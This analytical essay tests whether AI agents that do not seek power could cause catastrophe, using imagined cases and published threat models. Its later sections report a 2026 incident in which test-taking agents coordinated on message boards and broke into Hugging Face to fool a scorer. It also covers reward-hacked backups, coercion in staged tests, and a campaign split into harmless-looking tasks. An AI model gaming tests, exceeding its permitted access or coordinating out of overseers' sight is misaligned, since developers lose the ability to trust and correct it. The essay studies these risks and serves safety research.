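Another commenter argued that governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for roughly 40% of the world's economy and a larger share of its AI and computing industries, and such powers are willing to invade small countries over far less than the survival of their own people. With AI advisers that did not lie to them, their leaders would know what was coming, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. Critch, who was less confident, put the chance at 10% or more that, within this century, two or more cultures would lose control of their technology by competing with each other, until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI-enabled power at about 3% at most.

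Christiano seems right about the ending, because a firm that knowingly uses up its owners' last drinking water is not aligned with them in any useful sense. Critch's argument is stronger for the earlier stages, where every firm can serve its owners faithfully and still leave all of them worse off, as the water agents do. Honest agents would improve the odds even in those stages, because they could tell their clients that the aquifer had ten years left and help them negotiate a limit. The clients would still have to agree on the limit, meter the wells and enforce it on buyers who had not signed.

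## When large-scale harm becomes a catastrophe

The 2010 market crash was over within an hour, the Amazon outage in about a day and the CrowdStrike outage in less than two weeks. All three were expensive, but people still had the money, skills and equipment to repair the damage. A catastrophe in Turner's sense would have to destroy that ability to recover.

### Four thresholds

People call at least four different outcomes catastrophic, and harm can cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others.

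| Outcome | What happens | Is it a catastrophe in Turner's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death | A large share of humanity dies | Only if the survivors cannot rebuild |
| Civilisational collapse | Governments, trade and essential services stop working across the world | Only if people never recover |
| Extinction | Nobody survives | Yes |
| Permanent loss of human control | People survive but can no longer change the decisions that matter most | Yes, unless whoever or whatever is in control lets people get what they want |

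*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) sets a similar threshold, existential catastrophe as Carlsmith's argument defines it. Bales takes the definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose examples include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. On both definitions, the number of deaths does not by itself determine whether a disaster qualifies. If half of humanity died, it would be the worst disaster in history, but about four billion people would remain, and they could rebuild if they still had farmland, tools and knowledge. People could also lose control permanently without anyone dying.

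### Why people could stop these agents

People can correct agents that don't seek power, which is the main reason to doubt that such agents could cause any of these outcomes. An AI that seeks power has a reason to hide what it is doing, copy itself to other computers and find a way around each countermeasure. Agents that meet the working definition do none of this. If a developer tells the million office assistants in Case A to stop shutting down software, they stop, and if the developer then adds a safeguard, they don't look for a way past it.

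A rough formula for the lasting damage is

lasting damage = harm per day × (days to notice + days to stop) − damage that people can repair

A power-seeking AI may try to lengthen both delays and sabotage the repairs. If the agents seek no power, the delays and repairs depend on people, who can also learn from each failure and prevent the next.

*Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), a survey of stories about AI catastrophe, questions a story by Christiano in which AI systems pursue whatever people can easily measure, such as sales or approval. People keep the systems on course for a while by choosing better measures and passing new laws, but they fall further behind, until human values no longer shape where society is going. The reviewers find it less believable that people would fail to solve these problems if no AI was working against them. Without a sudden jump in AI ability, people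 might go on finding acceptable measures, perhaps with help from AI. Christiano seems to have imagined some power-seeking in the story, but the reviewers left it out to distinguish the story from others they discuss.

Going by the formula, the objection could fail in four ways. The harm might come so fast that even a short delay is too long, or people might be unable to repair it. It might build up so slowly that nobody notices in time. Or people might depend on the agents so heavily that stopping them would be a disaster in itself.

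### Harm faster than any response

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch imagines a "flash war" between two countries. Each uses AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically against any attack it detects, with enough force to annihilate the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

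The system that malfunctions isn't trying to gain anything, and it doesn't need to hide or resist shutdown, because the war starts before anybody can switch it off. But it can do so much harm only because the two states had already built the weapons, aimed them at each other and connected them to a detector that could be wrong.

In Critch's other version, people read the detector's output and decide whether to launch. War still follows, because both countries have publicly ordered their teams to retaliate if they see an attack, and the malfunction makes one team believe an attack is under way.

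Some invented numbers show how much those orders matter. Suppose each country's system has a 1% chance every year of raising a convincing false alarm, and any false alarm starts the war. The chance of war within 30 years is then about 45%. If officers check the alarms and recognise nine in ten as false, the chance falls to about 6%. If they have to retaliate whatever they think, it is about 45% again.

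Critch accepts that one could call the flash war an accident, and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But he says the countries' habit of answering threats with threats is also an essential cause. The risk is structural because it comes from deep distrust between the countries and the lack of any way to calm a crisis. He thinks a slow war might be less likely to cause extinction, since it leaves more time for someone to make peace, but it could still kill everyone if each side reluctantly went on building robots to hunt the other's citizens.

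Critch stipulates that the flash war leaves no survivors. A real war might kill billions of people and still leave enough survivors to rebuild, so mass death is more plausible than extinction.

None of the three imagined cases meets the condition of speed on its own. The assistants in Case A do all their damage in a morning, but most of it is lost work, and people have days or weeks to respond. The cascade in Case B can spread within seconds, but frozen payments and offices without power harm people much more slowly than missiles do. The aquifer in Case C takes ten years to run dry. Case B could become a flash war if a military system mistook the blackout for the start of an attack, but only if a state had already given that system the authority to retaliate or told officers to obey it.

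### Harm that people cannot undo

Every death is irreversible, but humanity has recovered from disasters that killed millions. To cross Turner's threshold, the harm would have to permanently destroy something survivors need in order to recover, such as fertile land, a stable climate or essential knowledge.

A shared error could destroy knowledge if the assistants in Case A deleted records instead of shutting down software. Suppose a hospital keeps three backups, each managed by a different agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of wiping its copy after reading the notice. The chance of losing all three copies is one in a million if the agents' errors are independent, but one in a hundred if the agents always err together.

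Even so, a million offices could lose their files without humanity losing its knowledge. People would still have printed books, computers that were offline that morning and their own memories. An error that destroyed humanity's ability to rebuild would have to do damage far beyond the systems the agents manage.

Case C includes a loss that may be irreversible, because seawater can ruin an empty aquifer. But one ruined aquifer is a local disaster. People can bring in water or move away, though both are expensive and some people may die. To threaten humanity, agents would have to exhaust many water supplies at about the same time, or damage something that the whole world shares. Agents everywhere might do this if they had similar instructions, but hydrologists and governments would see water levels falling for years before the supplies ran out.

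The flash war meets this condition as well as the condition of speed, since nobody can recall the missiles or revive the dead. Both problems come from how the states set up their response to a suspected attack. If that response only put forces on alert, a malfunction would lead to some lost sleep and wasted money, however quickly the system reacted.

### Harm too gradual to notice

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may permanently change the climate.

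Her main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and targeted propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments struggling with crises at home fail to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

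Somebody orchestrates the attack, so this isn't a clear example of catastrophe without power-seeking or malice. But Kasirzadeh's general account requires only that something relatively small triggers the collapse of a fragile society. The assistants in Case A could do that by accident if they shut down a million offices in the world of 2040, though the same error today would be only an expensive nuisance.

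Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly spread to the rest, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect wider collapses, but not necessarily permanent ones. A pandemic that disrupts the whole world can still end, and connected regions can also help each other. Her argument would be stronger if she gave an example of something that people everywhere would lose and could not replace.

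People could also lose control slowly through gradual disempowerment. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If machines do all of this better or more cheaply, institutions can grow without looking after people. Anyone who resists replacing people with machines falls behind those who don't.

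*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea to three parts of society. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their say in economic decisions. In culture, AI produces much of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an efficient bureaucracy in which citizens have no effective voice. These changes reinforce one another. For example, a government that collects most of its taxes from automated firms depends less on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to listen when they complain about losing their jobs.

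No AI agent has to seek power in this account. Each may do exactly what its owner asks, as people hand over one decision after another. The harm is hard to see because handing over any single decision gives up little control. A bank that lets an agent approve small loans still seems to be under human control, even after it raises the loan limit a year later.

Critics doubt that the owners would let this happen to them. Shareholders and politicians usually want to keep their power, and they could ask their AI systems whether a proposed change would make them lose control. If the systems answered honestly, the owners would have good reason to refuse any change that would. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people end up controlling everything, which would be terrible for everyone else but would not disempower all of humanity.

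Defenders reply that competition may leave the owners little choice. Suppose one firm lets its AI do whatever makes the firm stronger, while a rival requires people to approve every important decision. The rival is slower and may go out of business. But its owners could let an aligned AI run the firm just as freely and decide only how to spend the profits. Critch and Christiano had much the same disagreement, and who is right depends on whether keeping people in charge puts a firm at a lasting disadvantage or only a small one.

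Jedlička makes a different criticism, which he also applies to Kasirzadeh. Both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse, but they leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, organised resistance and political conflict. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He also points out that people act on what they believe is coming. Customers who expect a healthy bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to displace them may act long before it does.

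This is a strong objection to the idea that nobody would notice. It is weaker as reassurance, because resistance can fail, and Jedlička himself thinks fear of advanced AI could cause some of the worst disruption. He argues that more futures are possible than the gradual scenarios allow, including some in which people reverse the trend and some in which they fight over it.

Case C shows that noticing the harm isn't enough to stop it. The agents are obedient, so people who saw the aquifer falling could switch them all off that afternoon. But this would do little to stop the overuse, because the farms and factories could still buy the same water themselves.

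Cases A and B are too sudden to meet this condition, though the weaknesses behind them could build up unnoticed. For example, the staff of an office may find out only when their assistant fails that none of them remembers how to work without it.

### When switching the agents off is a disaster

Suppose agents schedule all of a city's food deliveries. Shops and homes hold ten days of food, and people would need sixty days to learn to do the scheduling. If the city switched all the agents off at once, the food would run out fifty days before people could schedule deliveries themselves.

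That makes a sudden stop very dangerous, but agents that seek no power would not object to a slow one. The city could replace a sixtieth of them each day and never run short. Its dependence therefore keeps harmful agents in place only if it can't tolerate the harm for sixty days or if people can no longer learn the work. A power-seeking AI could exploit that dependence by resisting even gradual replacement, whereas these agents would help train their successors.

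People might still put off gradually replacing the agents, because doing so costs money and a city that gave up its agents would fall behind one that kept them. As in Critch's Production Web, people who depended on the agents might also resist a shutdown, and they could be right that an immediate one would cause them to starve.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar route to gradual loss of control. AI becomes so useful that firms adopt it everywhere, and people lose their paid work and can no longer afford what they need to survive. The paper classifies this risk as unintentional and involving many agents. It concludes that much of the response would have to come after the technology exists, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Correcting individual agents would achieve little, since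 none of them is doing its job badly. Governments could prevent the worst outcome by sharing out what the machines produce, so the catastrophe also depends on governments failing to do this.

Dependence is most dangerous in Case B, because the cascade shuts systems down without anyone deciding to. If cloud services, electricity and payments all need one another to restart, repairs could take longer than food supplies last. A worldwide failure of that kind could kill enormous numbers of people, even though every agent would obey an order to help. This is probably the most believable way for any of the three cases to lead to mass death.

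It would still fall far short of extinction or permanent loss of control. Some regions would have local food and water, and survivors could farm and rebuild without the agents. Cities can also reduce the danger by storing more food, practising manual work and ensuring that each essential service can restart independently. A society that did none of this would be taking a risk similar to that of the two states that connected their weapons to a detector.

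Case A would carry the same danger if the assistants ran hospitals and water systems instead of offices. In Case C, people depend on the water far more than on the agents, whose work they could easily do themselves.

### When separate harms make one another worse

Each condition is hard to meet alone, so a catastrophe may be more likely to come from several problems at once. Bales calls this a polycrisis. In his model, AI causes multiple harms, which interact to become much worse than the sum of their separate effects and result in an existential catastrophe.

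Bales begins with a world like the present one. No single actor dominates it, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent is so insatiable that it would conquer the world to achieve its goal. Even so, AI might enable cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and biological weapons, cause accidents, put people out of work and concentrate wealth. Most of these harms would be far from catastrophic on their own. To give a sense of their scale, Bales cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

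The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond to problems. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which leaves governments less able to act. Repeated emergencies use up money and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people, who have the most influence, can protect themselves from many of the effects, so they may have the least reason to help. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

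Problems that are each manageable alone can together destroy a society's capacity to repair harm. Suppose a society can repair 10 units of harm a year. Two problems that each do 4 units of harm a year cause no lasting damage. A third of the same size brings the total to 12, so 2 units go unrepaired. If every unrepaired unit reduces the next year's capacity by one, capacity falls to 8, then 4, then zero.

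The numbers are invented, and the model doesn't include people responding to trouble by increasing their capacity. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to better regulation and so reduce other harms. He concentrates on how things could go wrong because he wants to show only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve attention. He compares this to NASA studying how a space mission could fail without claiming that it will.

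He sees three main routes from a polycrisis to existential catastrophe. The first is extreme power concentration, in which a few people, companies or countries use AI to gain lasting control. The second is systemic control loss, in which competing groups hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow interests or poor measures of what people want. The third is AI takeover, which is easier when people have already given AI systems power and can no longer organise a defence.

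Of the three, only systemic control loss could happen without people or AI systems seeking power. If all three are possible, agents that seek no power may matter mostly because they weaken a society that power-seeking people or AI systems then take over. Case A or B could contribute to this without being a catastrophe itself, for example by exhausting the engineers and officials who would have to respond to a takeover.

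### How likely is it?

No one seems to have estimated the probability that AI agents that don't seek power will cause a catastrophe in Turner's sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), the nearest thing to an official assessment, describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is and gives no probability of its own.

Existing estimates do not isolate the probability of catastrophe from AI agents that seek no power. Carlsmith's original 5% was a personal estimate for power-seeking AI. *Threat Model Literature Review* notes that it was a lower bound, because some scenarios do not fit all of his premises, and that he would have added a couple of percentage points for them. That adjustment is not a separate estimate for catastrophes without power-seeking. Critch's estimate of at least 10% for extinction through competition does not separate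 competitors that seek power from those that don't.

Kasirzadeh gives no probability for accumulative catastrophe and warns that the data for numerical estimates of existential risk may be scarce or unreliable. Jedlička considers the gradual scenarios rather unlikely as written but also gives no probability.

Estimating the risk of catastrophe would require estimating how often many agents fail together, how often such a failure becomes a worldwide emergency, and how often people then fail to recover. Past outages provide some evidence about the first, though mostly from conventional software. There are no modern examples of people failing to recover from a worldwide emergency, and the chance of recovery would depend heavily on choices that people have yet to make, such as how much food to store and whether to let a machine launch missiles.

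## Whether the group itself seeks power

A defender of Turner's conjecture can accept that no agent in the three imagined cases seeks power and still deny that the cases are counterexamples. A person may seek power even though none of their brain cells seeks anything. Similarly, many agents with narrow jobs might make up one larger agent that has a goal of its own and seeks power. The conjecture would then apply to the group.

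The defence works only if we can distinguish a group that is an agent from a crowd that happens to do damage.

### What makes a group an agent

In their book *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count anything as an agent if it has states that represent the world, as beliefs do, states that motivate it, as desires do, and the capacity to process these states and act on them (as described in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, 2016). This definition doesn't require a brain or feelings, so an organisation can qualify. Their examples include companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities, and List (2021) adds courts.

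A group's attitudes come entirely from its members and how they are organised, but they need not match what the members think. Suppose three AI agents manage a factory's water. They will buy all the valley's water rights, to shut out rivals, only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

| | Will water run short? | Would rivals take the factory's share? | Can the factory afford the rights? | Buy them? |
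|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the group follows its answers |

None of the three agents would buy the rights alone, and all three would reject the purchase if they voted on it directly. But if they vote question by question and act on the results, they buy the rights and gain control over their rivals, which is not part of their job. A group can therefore adopt a power-seeking plan that none of its members would choose, and whether it does so depends on its rules as well as its members.

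Pettit thinks that calling a group an agent adds nothing when everybody in it obeys one leader, because we can describe everything the group does by describing individuals. If one AI agent gave all the orders and sought control, the conjecture would already cover that case, and the defender would not need to appeal to a group agent.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains a looser test for readers who want to treat Critch's robust processes (those that continue whichever agents carry out their steps) as agents. Such a process counts as an agent if its boundary cuts across the boundaries of the agents that host it and it tends to keep working when somebody interferes with one of them. Critch's example of a group walking to a restaurant seems to pass, since the walk involves each walker's legs and dinner plans but not their thoughts about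 work, and it can continue for a while without any one walker.

Critch does not recommend using the word this way, because he thinks it would confuse more than it helps. He wants people to look for feedback loops that do not belong to any of the usual characters in stories about the future, and calling the loop another character would defeat the purpose. Another reason for caution is that his test does not cover beliefs or goals. A traffic jam can last for hours as cars leave at the front and others join at the back, and it continues when one driver turns off, but we learn nothing by attributing goals to it.

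### The three cases and the economy

One way to look for a goal is to imagine blocking the result, because an agent with a goal will often try another route to it.

Suppose one office in Case A stops its assistant from shutting down software. The other assistants carry on without knowing that anything happened, and none of them steps in to finish the job. A million assistants each hold the same mistaken belief, but they have no view as a group and no way to form one.

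The agents in Case B respond to one another, but nothing steers them towards a collapse. If one bank's agent went on confirming payments, no other agent would try to make it stop, and the cascade would be smaller. Many of the firms involved are group agents by List and Pettit's standard, but none of them wants the collapse either.

Case C looks a little more like a group pursuing a goal, because another farm may take the water that one buyer gives up. But if rainfall doubled, the aquifer would fill, since each purchasing agent buys only what its client needs. A group that aimed to empty the aquifer would buy more.

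A competitive economy is harder to classify. Its prices carry information about the world because they rise when goods become scarce. In Critch's Production Web scenario, competition keeps production growing no matter which jobs firms automate first, and production moves abroad if one country tightens its rules. An observer could predict much of the economy's behavior by treating higher production as its goal, which comes close to Carlsmith's modest standard for saying that a system plans.

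An economy, unlike a company or a court, has no procedure for settling what it believes or will do as a whole. It can run into a shortage that every firm in it foresees. Its apparent goal may be just a summary of what many firms do for profit. Even an economy with a goal would not necessarily seek power, because seeking power means taking steps for the sake of the control they bring. When production moves abroad, each firm moves for its own reasons, and nobody has chosen the overall shift in order to weaken regulators.

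The firms inside the economy are much better candidates for groups that seek power. A firm staffed entirely by narrow agents, some forecasting sales and others drafting contracts, might buy up its competitors and campaign against regulation even though no agent in it wants anything beyond its own task. The defender is right about such firms. If they ruined humanity, it would be misleading to call that a catastrophe without power-seeking.

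### Why power might help a group more than its members

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect collective power-seeking. A group can overcome limits that help keep its individual members from being dangerous, such as narrow specialization or a lack of long-term planning and memory. Gaining power, surviving and competing with other groups may also be useful to the group even when they are not useful to a single member.

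Passing notes between agents weakens one reassurance about narrow agents, which is that they have too little time to profit from power. Carlsmith's coding agent has only ten minutes. But a thousand such agents working in sequence, each leaving notes for the next, have about a week, so the group can in principle pursue a plan that no single agent will see completed.

Hammond and colleagues call such discussions "necessarily quite speculative", because this kind of emergence is hard to identify in theory and in practice, so they draw on simpler AI systems and on biology. They add that advanced AI agents may form a larger agent more easily, since they can readily share information, copy themselves and update their behaviour. About a year and a half later, in July 2026, an incident at OpenAI provided much more direct evidence.

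### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while taking a test of hacking skill. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

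OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. The makers of the test estimate that about 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

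In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of the investigators writes that she had expected to find agents stealing answers. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to work out the right answer to any task. They did not trust it, because they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answer in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

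METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Many had several motives:

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
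| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read more than a thousand very long records. METR warns that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about and may have made them look better coordinated than they were.

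Even so, besides swapping tips, the agents divided up the work, reserved shared equipment and vetoed one another's plans. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a restricted data set. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea. The rules worked less well when an agent with a riskier proposal gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead.

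Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. One of them reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to put off the experiment for two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but METR describes only one that refused to take part for ethical reasons, and found none that tried to alert a human.

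### Members, group, both or neither

By the working definition, many of the members sought power. They tried to gain access to another company's systems, although their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. Two thirds of the agents in the sample showed a general interest in infrastructure or credentials, and some showed an interest in gaining abilities that might be useful to other agents later. A reader of Cotra's post suggested a simpler description than "rogue agency": the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that. This may well be true, but it describes power-seeking as a means to an end, which is what instrumental convergence predicts.

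Some members of the group may not have sought power. An agent that only analysed a file at another agent's request may have thought it was following instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments so readily.

The group also comes close to meeting List and Pettit's conditions. Its members shared a false belief about the scorer that guided hundreds of them for days. They shared the aim of finding a cheat that would work for everyone, and they had procedures for turning both into work. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing, so the shared aim was not just the sum of each agent's wish to pass its own test.

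The group was also not just a tool of one leader. The most active early coordinator sent about 20% of the assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, as others took over. The agent that founded the board handed its notes to a successor with more time left, so the work continued after the founder's part ended. The attack faded after a large share of the agents, including all its main coordinators, stopped at once early on 12 July. The investigators could not establish why they stopped.

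If this was a group agent, it sought power too, because it built up internet access and control of computers for its members to share. But its ambitions were narrow, and the attack lost momentum because the agents were finding nothing useful about the scorer. A group that valued control for its own sake would have had a reason to keep what it had gained.

The most natural answer is therefore that both the group and its members sought power, so the incident is a poor test of the defence, which concerns groups that seek power when their members do not. The incident does show how readily separate agents can join a common project. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

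Anderson points out two ways to describe the change. Contact with the group may have made each agent more misaligned, or the group may have been an agent less aligned than its members. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by giving the same agents the same tasks with and without the board, but the investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. Many agents were probably already trying to cheat when they found the board, so the group was probably not the only cause of the cheating.

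The description people choose affects which dangers they prepare for. The forum post *Safety's Second Way* argues that commentators treated the incident mainly as a warning about takeover by a single agent or model, and so neglected what researchers already knew about groups.

### Do such groups become more ambitious?

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He expects this to happen through formation, drift and selection.

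Formation concerns which agents look for partners. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck and turn to others for help, because the goal requires more computing, skill and access than one agent is likely to have. The agents in July sought out others mainly after getting stuck. Anderson expects that as agents improve, those that still get stuck will be the ones with the most ambitious goals. But the agents in July got stuck because of a faulty test. However capable agents become, people will sometimes give them impossible tasks, and those tasks may be modest.

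Drift is a change of goals within a group. If agents occasionally acquire new goals, agents with more ambitious goals will want more influence and may therefore try harder to spread those goals. Anderson calls this idea more speculative, and the July incident does not support it, because the group kept to the unambitious goal of doing well on its test. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, which also counts somewhat against it.

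Deleting groups' messages, whether deliberately or by accident, will tend to select for the groups with the most persistent goals. Anderson notes that OpenAI cleared an earlier message board without detecting it, and that agents later re-established one. METR's account suggests that no goal had to survive for this to happen. The wipe erased all the messages, and the agent that founded the main board in July did not know about another board that had started five hours earlier. Similar agents with similar problems seem to have had the same idea again. A persistent goal also need not be ambitious, since a group could keep returning to a very small one.

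Selection through training is more plausible. OpenAI says agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May. Anderson worries that later models could learn to form groups from records of such incidents, though he doesn't expect a large effect. He admits that the July incident is "mixed evidence" for his overall claim but thinks the pressures will strengthen as agents become more capable.

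Cotra is more alarmed, and personally thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and draw newer models into it. She says these agents were not trying very hard to hide from people. Her takeover scenario is still a forecast. The agents fooled a scorer, and their behaviour in July does not show that they aimed to take over a company.

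If Anderson is right, some populations that begin without seeking power will come to seek it. The purchasing agents in Case C would get stuck when the aquifer ran low. They might then find one another and agree to shut out new buyers, which would make the case one of power-seeking. His argument applies less to Cases A and B, which leave little time for a group to form and change its goals.

### The price of the defence

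The conjecture risks becoming untestable if its defenders go further and say that the water buyers already form a group that seeks water, or that the cascade seeks to spread. Any catastrophe in Turner's sense leaves people less able to get what they want, so we can always describe its cause as having taken that ability from them. If that is enough to make the cause a power-seeker, no catastrophe could count against the conjecture. The conjecture would also stop being useful, because calling a group power-seeking would no longer help us predict whether it will hide, resist correction or look for another route when people block it.

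The claim is testable only if its defender says what makes a group a power-seeking agent before looking at the harm. One reasonable requirement is that the group forms views and aims that guide its members, and works around obstacles to gain or keep control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to meet this requirement, and so would a firm that made its staff of narrow agents buy out every rival. The assistants in Case A, the cascade in Case B and the buyers in Case C do not meet it, at least as originally described.

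Critics of the conjecture also need a fixed standard, because a critic who looked only at individual agents could create a counterexample by splitting any power-seeking plan into small enough tasks. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for a spying campaign. As Anderson describes it, the hackers had the work split into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate agents. Someone who examined only those agents might find none that sought power, but the campaign was still an attempt to gain access and information that the hackers had no right to.

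## Whether such a catastrophe would refute the conjecture

The case against Turner's conjecture is a short argument:

1. There can be many misaligned AI agents, none of which seeks power.
2. The joint effects of what they do can be a catastrophe.
3. No AI's power-seeking would explain that catastrophe.
4. If the conjecture is true, an AI's power-seeking must explain it.

Therefore, the conjecture is false.

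The argument works only if the first two premises are true of the same agents at the same time. The purchasing agents in Case C, for example, may start shutting one another out when water runs short, which is also when the serious harm begins. If they do so before the harm becomes a catastrophe, they are not a counterexample.

The word "can" also needs care, because we can imagine a million agents doing almost anything. Turner claims only that agents would "realistically" take control from us to gain power for their own goals, so a counterexample has to be realistic, not just free of contradictions.

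### Are agents that make mistakes misaligned?

Recent writing on security tends to define misalignment by an AI's goals. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) calls a model misaligned when its goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what its developers or deployers intended. Writing about military AI, the think tank CNAS (2026) describes a misaligned system as one that pursues unintended objectives, and treats this as a separate risk from unreliability.

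None of the three cases satisfies premise 1 under these definitions, because the agents pursue the goals their owners intended, even when they misread a notice. A claim about misaligned AI therefore doesn't cover these cases, however much damage the agents do.

A case that does satisfy it isn't hard to construct. Coding agents sometimes cheat by writing a program that gives the expected answers in a test but doesn't work otherwise. In Case D, a million coding agents care about passing tests and not about whether their software works. They write backup systems for hospitals, banks and power stations. Every backup passes its tests, and nobody discovers that the backups are useless until the main systems fail. These agents have the wrong goal, and they need control over only the programs that people asked them to write.

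A goal like this can still lead to power-seeking. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to pass a test, and they broke into another company's systems when they couldn't find a safe way to pass it. The coding agents in Case D refrain from seeking power only as long as cheating is easy. Premise 1 is therefore plausible for faulty goals that an agent can easily satisfy, and less so for goals that agents struggle to achieve.

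Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, places current cases of misbehaviour in a grey area between unintentional harmful actions and persistent harmful goals. In staged tests, models under pressure have resisted correction and used coercion to achieve their goals. Musheno cautions that this does not show that released models are malicious, but adds that blackmail may already be a malign act even if the model uses it only as a means to an end.

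### Judging agents by their impact

In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner writes that the conjecture is only about impact alignment, not intent alignment, so he did not have goals in this sense in mind. An AI is impact-aligned if deploying it makes good things happen, and intent-aligned if it honestly tries to work out what we want and bring it about. Turner first stated the conjecture in terms of outer alignment, or whether the objective designers write down matches what they want. He later called that wording a mistake, because what matters is how the AI's behaviour affects us.

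Good intentions therefore don't excuse the assistants in Case A. An assistant that shuts down its own office's software for no reason has a bad impact, and premise 1 is true of a million such assistants.

But the impact of one agent may be very different from the impact of all of them:

| Case | Do the agents have faulty goals? | Does one agent do serious harm alone? | Do they do serious harm together? |
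|---|---|---|---|
| A: misread notice | No | Yes, to one office | Yes |
| B: cascade | No | Usually not | Yes |
| C: aquifer | Not by their clients' standards | No | Yes |
| D: useless backups | Yes | Yes, to one client | Yes |

One agent in Case C gains its client 2 units of water by drawing more than the sustainable amount for ten years, while the other users lose about 2 units spread among them all. It would be odd to call an agent misaligned for so small a transfer, but a thousand such agents together use up everybody's reserve against drought.

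Turner's definition of an aligned goal provides a way to judge one agent's goal but not a thousand agents with similar goals, so it does not settle which comparison to make. A defender of the conjecture could reply that if each agent's own impact is harmless, the agents are aligned and the case is irrelevant. That is a fair reply to Case C and much of Case B, but the defender must then concede that the conjecture has no bearing on how aligned agents could cause a catastrophe together.

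Cases A and D are the better counterexamples. Case A works if misalignment is defined by impact, and Case D works on either definition. Neither is very likely to become a catastrophe in Turner's sense, even combined with a cascade like Case B, so premise 2 is the weakest part of the argument if it is read as a forecast. We can still test the rest of the argument by assuming that society never recovers.

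### Power that agents seek and power that people give them

A defender of the conjecture can still say that power explains the catastrophe, because the errors would be harmless without it. An office assistant that misreads a notice does no damage unless it has permission to shut down software. The faulty missile detector in Critch's flash war can kill people only because two states connected it to their weapons.

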